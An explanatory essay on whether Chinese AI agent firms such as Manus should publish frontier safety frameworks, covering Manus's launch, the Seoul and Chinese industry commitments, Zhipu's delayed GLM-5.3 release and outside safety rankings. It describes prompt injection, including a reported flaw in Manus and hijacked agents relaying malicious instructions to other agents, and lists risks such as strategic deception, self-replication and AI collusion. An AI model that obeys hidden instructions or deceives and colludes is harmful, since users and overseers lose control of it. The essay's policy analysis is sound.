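# Should Chinese AI agent startups like Manus publish frontier safety frameworks?

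## What did Manus launch, and what did its critics say was missing?

Manus is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Butterfly Effect, a startup that Chinese founders began in Beijing in 2022, released it to invited users in March 2025. It drew wide attention because it seemed to match agents from far larger American companies. Commentators soon noticed that they could find nothing from the company on how it had tested the agent for safety.

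A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests for, what results would be unacceptable, and what it will do if it gets such results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. These companies wrote their frameworks for the very capable models they train themselves, and Butterfly Effect had trained no such model. The dispute over Manus is therefore partly about whether the company neglected a duty to its users and the public, and partly about whether a frontier safety framework would have fulfilled that duty.

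### The launch and the design

Fortune (2025) reported that Yichao Ji, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, called Manus "truly autonomous", and that a video demonstration led people to rush for a limited number of invitations. In the company's demonstration, a user gave Manus a compressed folder of résumés and described the job requirements, and the agent reviewed the applicants and produced a ranked shortlist. *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the agent did this inside a virtual computer with no human at the controls.

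Dean Ball, an AI policy writer then at the Mercatus Center, tried Manus and described it that month in Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters*. (He and others called the company Monica, after its earlier product, a browser assistant.) Manus navigated a train booking on Amtrak's website on its first attempt, a task OpenAI's agent, Operator, had consistently struggled with. Manus also lost track of one task and fell into an infinite loop on another, but Ball still judged it the best general computer-using agent he had tried. He tested only a couple of prompts, but Shawn Wang, who runs a community for AI engineers, said on the podcast ChinaTalk that Manus had also outperformed Operator in his members' side-by-side tests.

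None of this required a new foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which products are built. According to Ball, Manus combined an older version of Anthropic's Claude with models from Alibaba's Qwen family that it had fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes. It added scaffolding, the software that makes a model an agent by giving it tools, memory, plans and permissions. In such a system, the scaffolding sends a model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running code, and the virtual computer carries it out. The scaffolding then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action, until the task is finished or something goes wrong.

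Butterfly Effect was thus an application-layer company, building its products mainly on other firms' foundation models. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, described it as a product company rather than a research lab. The company decided which tools the agent had, which websites it could visit and when it had to stop and ask the user. It could retrain Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, but could not retrain Claude in the same way. It also depended on Anthropic for continued access to Claude, although Anthropic did not permit Claude's use in China.

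### How a frontier safety framework works

A developer begins a framework by naming a severe risk. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counted harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracked three routes to harm on that scale: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates its own improvement.

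For each risk, the developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background in the field create a known biological or chemical threat. It crosses the higher "Critical" threshold if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

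OpenAI then runs automated evaluations that it can repeat often, followed by slower, more thorough studies if the results warrant them. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate at that level, and it committed to halting further development until it had.

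In July 2025, OpenAI applied this procedure to ChatGPT agent, a close rival of Manus. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That decision brought the matching safeguards into force, including monitors that screened for dangerous biological content. OpenAI described the tests in a system card, a document that reports how a model or agent was tested for safety and what was found. The system card also covered prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent reading it obeys the attacker. OpenAI set no capability threshold for prompt injection and treated it as a product fault to test for and reduce. This distinction is important to what Manus's critics were asking for.

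### What the critics looked for

Ball wrote in his Hyperdimensional essay that he knew of no public comment by either founder on AI safety. He added that the company had no safety and security framework and had released no documentation of any safety measures, such as the tests of resistance to prompt injection he would have expected.

His evidence was weaker than the essay suggests. On ChinaTalk he said that he had not checked the company's website thoroughly, but would be very surprised to find a framework there. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon and appeared on the same episode, had searched and found no statement by the chief executive about safety. The case that Manus had no safety policy therefore rested on one person's search and another's well-informed guess, both within days of an invitation-only launch. Manus could have had internal rules that it had not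 published, but nobody in the discussion disputed that it had no public safety policy.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *AI #107*. He called Manus "glitchy" and wrote that it had no guardrails and made no attempt to defend against prompt injection. He thought the company had tuned a demonstration to a small range of tasks that would please influencers, and had released it at a stage when other developers would have kept it private and continued building.

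Mowshowitz was describing the product, while Ball was mostly describing the company's safety documentation. A company could publish a careful framework on biological weapons and still ship an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a PDF, or it could defend its agent well and publish nothing. Mowshowitz reported no test of his own, and "no guardrails" cannot be literally true of a system that ran partly on Claude, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. The charge makes sense if it means that Butterfly Effect added no guardrails of its own. People disagree about whether a model maker's safeguards are enough once somebody else has turned the model into an agent.

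### The case for shipping anyway

Ball wrote that the lack of a framework was, on balance, "probably a good thing". He argued that agents have real security problems, but that developers are unlikely to solve them just by thinking about them. In his view, someone has to put an agent into real use to learn which vulnerabilities and harms occur and which are only theoretical. He likened this to OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in stages and learns from each release, and he applauded the Manus team for having the "chutzpah to simply ship".

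Ball's underlying worry was about the United States. Manus had shown its agent working in hiring, real estate and finance, which are all heavily regulated, and an American company offering the same thing could expect questions from regulators and possibly lawsuits. OpenAI also had a reputation to lose, unlike an unknown startup. Ball thought these pressures, some of them reasonable, helped explain why a small Chinese company had shipped a better product than any American company he knew of.

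Krishnan went further and objected to the word "safety". He said on the podcast that the problems with present-day agents were engineering and misuse, and that people were using a vocabulary from 2023 that had developed around much larger dangers. Prompt injection was new and needed solving, he said, but no one could solve it without deploying something. "I'd like to see them work properly before we leash them", he said, and he was glad that a company without a responsible scaling policy (Anthropic's name for its framework) was showing what could be done. He did want people to work on liability in parallel, to prepare for when an agent's mistake inside a drug company or an internet provider does serious damage.

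Ball also argued that a dentist who wants to automate a practice gains little from knowing that OpenAI evaluates its models for biological weapons risk. The dentist needs to know whether the agent will leak patient records or book the wrong appointment, and who pays if it does. This bears directly on whether a framework is the right document to publish.

Mowshowitz agreed that American rules risk slowing the spread of useful AI, but he doubted that fear of legal trouble would stop an American startup from releasing something like Manus. He thought the chutzpah Ball praised was the absence of any security effort in a product that "no sane man would ever use" for the tasks where it had an advantage.

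The argument for deploying first works well for faults that are easy to repair, such as a botched train booking, which teaches the developer something and does little harm. It does not extend to the harms for which OpenAI set its thresholds, because nobody would choose to discover that a model helps novices make pathogens by waiting for a novice to succeed. Ball and Krishnan were discussing browsers and bookings, and did not claim that the argument covers such harms.

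Even within those limits, learning from deployment works only if what people discover reaches someone who will fix it. In June 2025 a security researcher reported a prompt-injection flaw in Manus through the ordinary support email address, the only channel he could find. When he published *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* on Embrace The Red, it was still unclear what the company would fix. Use of the product had exposed a fault, as Ball predicted, but the researcher had no proper place to report it and got no clear answer, which supported at least part of Mowshowitz's complaint. Users could not count on the courts to apply pressure either. Ball said that an American harmed by Manus would almost certainly have no workable claim against the company short of suing in Beijing. When Ball tested the train booking, he stopped before paying because he had no reason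 to trust the company with his card.

Wright and Echols (2025), in *The real message from China's latest AI sensation*, an article in Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter, accepted Mowshowitz's description of the product but drew a different conclusion. They thought a single country could do little about it. The economist Tyler Cowen had remarked that there was no clear way to keep a foreign-made agent out of American computer systems, and Wright and Echols added that a hijacked agent could do damage across borders even if no American used it. For example, they warned that an attacker might use compromised agents to pass malicious instructions to other agents. They classed such agents with pandemics and cross-border pollution, and called for new norms, binding agreements between the United States, China and other countries, some guaranteed transparency, and perhaps treaties.

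This argument is more about where agents are heading than about Manus as it stood in March 2025, when it could barely complete some of its tasks. It also calls for a treaty, which no company can create alone. A published framework would supply a little of the transparency that Wright and Echols wanted, but a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and a treaty is meant to prevent such unilateral changes.

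### Singapore, Meta and Beijing

Manus has since moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore, in mid-2025. On December 29, 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal that the press valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On April 27, 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission issued a one-line statement that prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to withdraw the transaction, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). On August 11 Manus told its customers in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be independent again and would have to delete some data from the Meta period. It gave September 1 as the date of its formal return to independence. On October 8 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and joined by Tencent,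 HSG and ZhenFund, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

Whether Manus is still a Chinese company depends on the criteria used. *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots* (2026), by a Chinese disputes lawyer, describes it as a textbook case of a company with its shell offshore and its roots onshore. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., develops and operates Manus, but engineers at a Beijing company built the early version, and Xiao Hong still held 28% of that Beijing company in early 2025. The lawyer notes that the regulator prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project", a word that may cover the technology and the team as well as the shares. The order gave no reasons, so this reading is an inference. Beijing ordered the reversal of a Singapore company's sale to an American one, and Meta and Manus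 complied. Manus is Chinese in its origins, its founders and some of its main investors, and above all because Chinese regulators can compel it to act. They used that power to control who owned Manus, and the order contained nothing about how the agent should behave.

### What Manus publishes now

Manus does publish material on security. In April 2026, while Meta still owned it, its security page (Manus' *Security*) listed SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects customer data, and certificates for two international standards, ISO 27001 on information security and ISO 27701 on privacy. The company also said there that it encrypts data, checks employees' backgrounds and runs penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its systems. That month, its help centre had nine articles under Manus' *Privacy and policies*, on topics such as who can see a user's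 tasks and whether minors may use the product. In one of them, the company said in general terms that it has technical, organizational and physical safeguards for users' information.

These commitments to protect stored data from intruders and careless staff are worthwhile, and a business customer would want them. But Manus could pass an audit on all of them while its agent still obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page. Manus did not mention a frontier safety framework, a system card or any test for prompt injection on its security page or in the help centre's list.

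The company's announcements since it left Meta have been about the product. In its September statement, Manus called itself an "independent agent lab" and promised an agent that would interact more directly with the world and act "more proactively on your behalf". The statement did not mention safety. Later that month it released Manus 2.0, which runs on Cascade, its own new scaffolding. Ifeng (凤凰网) reported in Chinese in October 2026 that, in one test configuration, Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the company's previous system, finished tasks in 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run. The report gave no figure for how often prompt injections succeed against the new agent.

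## What have Chinese AI developers promised on safety, and has Zhipu kept its promise?

Butterfly Effect had never promised to publish a safety framework, so it broke no promise when it launched Manus without one. Three Chinese model developers promised to publish one when they signed an international agreement. Zhipu, a Beijing company that now trades as Z.ai, was the first to sign. A larger group of Chinese companies has signed a domestic pledge that resembles the international agreement but leaves out its strictest duties.

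### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them. It must also describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

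A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. This exception could cover the results of a test on a dangerous model, but hardly an entire framework, because signatories agreed to publish one to show that they were keeping their other promises.

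The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because they cover systems as well as models, an agent that runs on another company's model is not automatically exempt. But a company whose products are less capable than the leading ones can argue that the commitments do not yet require it to publish a framework.

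Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, although the organizers had approached others before the Seoul summit (Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by February 2025, when officials last added names to the list (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

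None of the three appears to have published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation organization METR, counts twenty signatories and twelve companies with published policies. The twelve include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. Some Western signatories are also late. Mistral, a French developer that signed in Seoul, still had no full framework in mid-2026.

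### Zhipu since it signed

Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline. Late that year it said it was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster caused by AI. In January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to June 3, still recorded that Zhipu had "no published framework".

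That same month Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Popa (2026) noted in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Beijing was then considering whether to restrict foreign access to China's best open models. Many researchers share Tang's view, but it is hard to reconcile with an agreement that sometimes requires a company to withhold a model altogether.

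A month later Zhipu did withhold a model for two weeks. It announced on August 14 that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would delay releasing the weights (the model's parameters) to the public. Only selected security partners would have access while Zhipu tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

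Zhipu also published its test results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit real vulnerabilities, it scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's 24.4% but well behind the two American models. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Axios reported that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so only the speed of the improvement can have surprised the company.

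Zhipu's model card gives no score at which the company would have kept the weights private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two weeks of testing could have stopped the release or only postponed it. The weights are now public, and Zhipu has acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use them. Under the Seoul commitments, it should have decided in advance what level of risk was intolerable and released the model only if the remaining risk was below that level.

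In late September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and that people could easily use it to produce harmful content. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. Zhipu could have helped them by publishing what its own two weeks of tests found about the safeguards.

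Zhipu's other announcements that autumn were about different subjects. In September it promised business customers an option under which it would not retain their data, according to China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). In November it released GLM-5.4, which can also interpret images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). No safety framework appears to have followed by early December. As a listed company, Zhipu must also disclose material risks in its stock exchange filings. These disclosures would fulfil the Seoul promise only if they included thresholds and the steps Zhipu would take on reaching them.

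Zhipu's best defence depends on how frontier AI is defined. In February 2025 it could have argued that its models did not yet match the most advanced ones, although it had signed an agreement meant for companies building such models. That argument is hard to make for GLM-5.3, at least in cybersecurity. Zhipu has broken its promise to publish a framework, but it has kept parts of its other promises. It assessed a dangerous capability before releasing the weights, involved outside partners and disclosed how strong the capability was.

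### The AIIA commitments

China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, released its own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The text, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces in English, contains six promises:

1. Appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialized teams and manage risk throughout development and deployment.
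2. Test models before release or update, using experts who try to make them misbehave (red-teaming).
3. Protect training data, business secrets and users' personal data.
4. Secure the hardware and software on which AI systems run, and prepare for security incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures and explain what models can and cannot do.
6. Research frontier risks and share the findings.

In the sixth promise, signatories agree to assess risks such as bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications, including agents based on large models. This commits them to research on agents, but a company can do that research without testing the agent it sells.

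Seventeen companies signed first: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Megvii, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant Group, 360, SenseTime, MiniMax, Tencent, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile. They included all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. Butterfly Effect, which launched Manus three months later, was not among the seventeen.

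Singer concluded from their shared language that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. Both sets of signatories promise red-teaming, transparency and internal structures for managing risk. The texts differ most in the commitments that might require a company to stop work.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, by February 2025 | No, though companies promise to disclose their safety measures |
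| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no explicit duty to publish them |
| Risk that safeguards cannot contain | No development or deployment | No equivalent duty |
| Data and infrastructure | Mainly the security of unreleased model weights | Detailed duties on data, access and penetration testing |
| Open-source releases | No specific duty | "Appropriate safety measures" |
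| Agents | Within scope if they are frontier systems | A subject for risk research |

Singer suggested that red lines might have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it embraced AI, after years of tough regulation of technology companies. A company can keep all six AIIA promises without writing a frontier safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek either, but unlike Zhipu, neither company had promised one.

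AIIA has since addressed agents more directly. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which did not name them. Manus, then owned by Meta, was probably not among them. The group is small compared with AIIA's 1,439 member organizations, a figure from SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. Some large developers have also acted on their own. The October briefs in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and restrictions on using Kimi, a Chinese model, for cyberattacks.

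### What Chinese rules already require

A Chinese developer that publishes no framework may still have many legal duties. Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China must file their models with regulators, moderate content and comply with data rules. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. In February 2026 internet regulators acted against false information spread without such labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Existing rules apply to an agent whenever it does something they regulate, as DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) explained.

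Network operators must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines on classifying and responding to incidents involving AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that these are practice guidelines and do not explicitly address frontier risks, and that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law created no binding duties for developers.

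The authorities added several rules in 2026. In April they issued measures requiring companies to set up ethics committees that must review AI projects before they proceed, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. On May 8, eleven days after it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, the National Development and Reform Commission issued, with two other agencies, national guidelines on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) announced.

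The agencies divided agents by the sector in which they are used. In high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, companies will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. In low-risk sectors, companies will regulate themselves. Users must be able to see what an agent is doing and make the final decision. The guidelines also set a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. A general-purpose agent like Manus does not fit easily into these sector categories, since the same product can book a train or summarize a patient's records.

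Officials have paid particular attention to prompt injection. In March 2026 China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned that it could make OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, leak data. The following month TC260 published a 90-page report that identifies eleven threats to agents and proposes eight new standards. These documents come closer than the Seoul commitments to what Dean Ball looked for from Manus in 2025.

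A voluntary framework would duplicate little of existing Chinese law. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) observed in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, after China's main AI conference, that Chinese labs tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance. They found that regulators concentrate on content and information security, and much less on catastrophic misuse. A developer can therefore label every image and file every model without deciding how much help with a biological weapon would be too much. A Chinese company might still reasonably question what a framework would add, since regulators can already take its product off the market and a published promise gives critics another standard to hold it to.

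Government testing does not fill this gap for the public. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, released safety evaluations of 15 models, four of them Zhipu's. It rated nine as medium risk, but most of its published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In the academy's early 2026 tests, many agents still struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Customers and foreign governments usually do not know which products did badly, though officials may.

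The redundancy argument is even weaker for a startup that serves only customers abroad. China's rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so such a company could escape most of the duties that supposedly make a framework unnecessary, even if its founders and engineers are Chinese.

Chinese officials are paying more attention to severe AI risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models in the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 released the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September. The committee warned in the preface of automated cyberattacks and of AI that might improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, and it added an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The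 framework is national guidance, and each company would still have to decide what it would test and when it would stop.

### A template from Shanghai

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a template in 2025 that a Chinese company could use to make those decisions. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework includes the thresholds and the duty to halt that the AIIA commitments lack. For each severe risk, a developer sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. Below the yellow line, it can deploy the model and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it has to strengthen safeguards and control deployment more tightly. Above the red line, it must suspend development or deployment.

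The laboratory has tried the method on existing models. In its first report it tested for seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

It described its lines as preliminary, which is fair, since nobody yet knows exactly which test score indicates an intolerable danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February. Zhipu could have adapted this template for GLM-5.3 and announced its red line for cyberattacks before the two weeks of testing.

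The template's creators also have some influence over future rules. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026, and Concordia AI is a member. Singer noted that a voluntary AIIA pledge from 2019 and 2020 formed a foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the working group writes red lines into national standards, companies that have already adopted them will have less to change.

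## How do outside evaluators grade Chinese developers' safety frameworks?

Two groups have compared what Chinese and foreign AI companies publish about safety. One grades companies that train leading models, and the other documents agents, including Manus. Most Chinese companies do badly in both comparisons, as do several Western ones. The groups also seem to disagree about whether Zhipu has a safety framework.

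### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covered nine companies, three of them Chinese: Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Manus was not among them, because the institute focuses on companies that have released the most capable models.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. They grouped the indicators into six domains, including safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The experts graded companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain,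 then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 (score) | Safety framework, July 2026 | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Zhipu | D | D- (0.88) | D- | No |
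| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | No |

Between the two editions, Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. Zhipu's fall is weak evidence that it became less careful, because the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer. The institute's report also lists OpenAI's grade as C in one place and C+ in another for the same score. The gap between Zhipu's and Anthropic's grades is far too large to be explained by these changes and inconsistencies.

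A framework counts directly for only a sixth of the overall score. If Zhipu published one that earned a B-, as Anthropic's did, its overall score would rise by about a third of a point, to roughly 1.2, which is still a D. Zhipu also received Fs for risk assessment, governance and existential safety (its preparation for AI that might escape human control). A company that followed a good framework would have to run more tests and decide who can stop a release, so some of those grades would probably rise too. Zhipu's best grade was a C-, compared with Meta's D-, for current harms, a domain that includes safety benchmarks and the record of real incidents.

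The reviewers graded Zhipu before it released GLM-5.3, so its risk assessment grade does not reflect the model's cyber tests or the delayed release of the model's weights.

### How a company with no framework can avoid an F

The reviewers' grading scale reserved F for companies with "no credible framework" and D for companies with a weak one. On a strict reading, all four companies that had published nothing would have received an F, but two of them, Zhipu and Alibaba, received a D-.

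The Future of Life Institute said reviewers gave some credit for signing safety commitments and a little more for having a dedicated safety team. Signing alone cannot explain the difference in grades, because DeepSeek signed the same AIIA commitments as Zhipu and Alibaba, Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, and both DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The safety teams probably explain it. Zhipu has a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who build safety classifiers and try to prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

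The evidence sheets may also have made Zhipu look better than it should have. Where a company had no framework, the institute showed reviewers the commitments that company had signed. It used the Seoul text for Mistral and the AIIA text for all three Chinese companies, although Zhipu had signed both. The AIIA text contains no duty to halt. The institute recorded Zhipu's unkept Seoul promise in the sheet for a different domain, so a reviewer who read only the framework sheet would have judged Zhipu against the weaker of its two promises.

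Chinese regulation also influenced the grades. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain so they would not judge Chinese companies by Western habits of voluntary self-governance and public documentation. It concluded that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership".

There was little regulation to credit in grading safety frameworks. The summary described binding local rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen that require advance assessment or review of high-risk AI, but these do not apply to the three companies, which are based in Beijing and Zhejiang. A national standard on risk management covers help with weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary. The law requires more on information sharing, where companies must report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities.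 DeepSeek is under the same national laws as Zhipu and Alibaba, so regulation cannot explain why it scored below them.

The institute also criticized the three companies for deferring entirely to government guidance, which it said amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. This criticism is fair for severe risks, since the institute found, in its own summary, no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses them. The criticism is less persuasive for ordinary harms, because a safeguard benefits users even when the company is required to adopt it.

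### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, including Manus, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that could carry out a task with little supervision and that anyone could use without engineering skills. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only information public by the end of 2025. They tried some of the products but did not test how safely any behaved.

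Eight of the fields concerned safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing, which isolates an agent from systems it could damage
- the types of risk the developer evaluated
- the results of its internal safety tests
- testing by outsiders
- benchmark performance
- a bug bounty or another way to report vulnerabilities
- known incidents and reported vulnerabilities

The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, tied for last with information in only one field each.

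Manus's single entry probably did not come from the company. Staufer and colleagues listed Manus among eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, and that listing alone would account for the entry. If so, they found nothing from Manus on guardrails, sandboxing or any safety test, nine months after Dean Ball complained that such documentation was missing. The audits and certificates on Manus's security page would not have raised its count, because the researchers recorded compliance standards in a separate category.

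Most of Manus's competitors also published little about safety. The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no outside testing for 23. Its *Further Details* reports that 13 of the agents showed frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models.

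### Does Zhipu have a framework?

Staufer and colleagues covered 30 agents, five of them from companies incorporated in China, and found a safety framework for only one of those five, Zhipu's. But the Future of Life Institute, which used evidence from up to five months later, found that Zhipu had published none. The dates do not explain the disagreement, because a framework that was public in December would normally still be public in June.

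The evaluators define a safety framework differently. Staufer and colleagues looked for any "AI safety/trust framework", and their instructions to annotators accepted "companywide safety documentation" as well as frontier safety frameworks, so a general account of how a company handles safety was enough. They gave Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as an example. The institute asked reviewers whether a company had identified severe risks, set measurable limits, planned safeguards and given someone the authority to act.

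Both findings about Zhipu can therefore be correct. The institute's test is much closer to what Zhipu promised in Seoul.

### How much of the problem is Chinese?

Even on the looser definition, 10 of the 30 agents had no framework documentation. At most four of the ten came from companies incorporated in China. Manus is very likely one of the others, because Staufer and colleagues listed it under the Cayman Islands, presumably its parent company's home at the time. If Manus counts as Chinese because of its founders and origins, the ten split about evenly between Chinese and non-Chinese companies.

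Chinese companies were still much more likely to lack a framework. Four of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had none, compared with about a quarter of the rest. Five agents is a very small sample, and one new framework from Moonshot would change the Chinese figure by 20 percentage points. But the institute found the same pattern among model developers. None of the three Chinese companies it assessed had a framework, while five of the six Western ones did.

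Mistral was the exception. It scored below every Chinese company even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's most demanding AI rules. It also did poorly on safety benchmarks, and its chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics".

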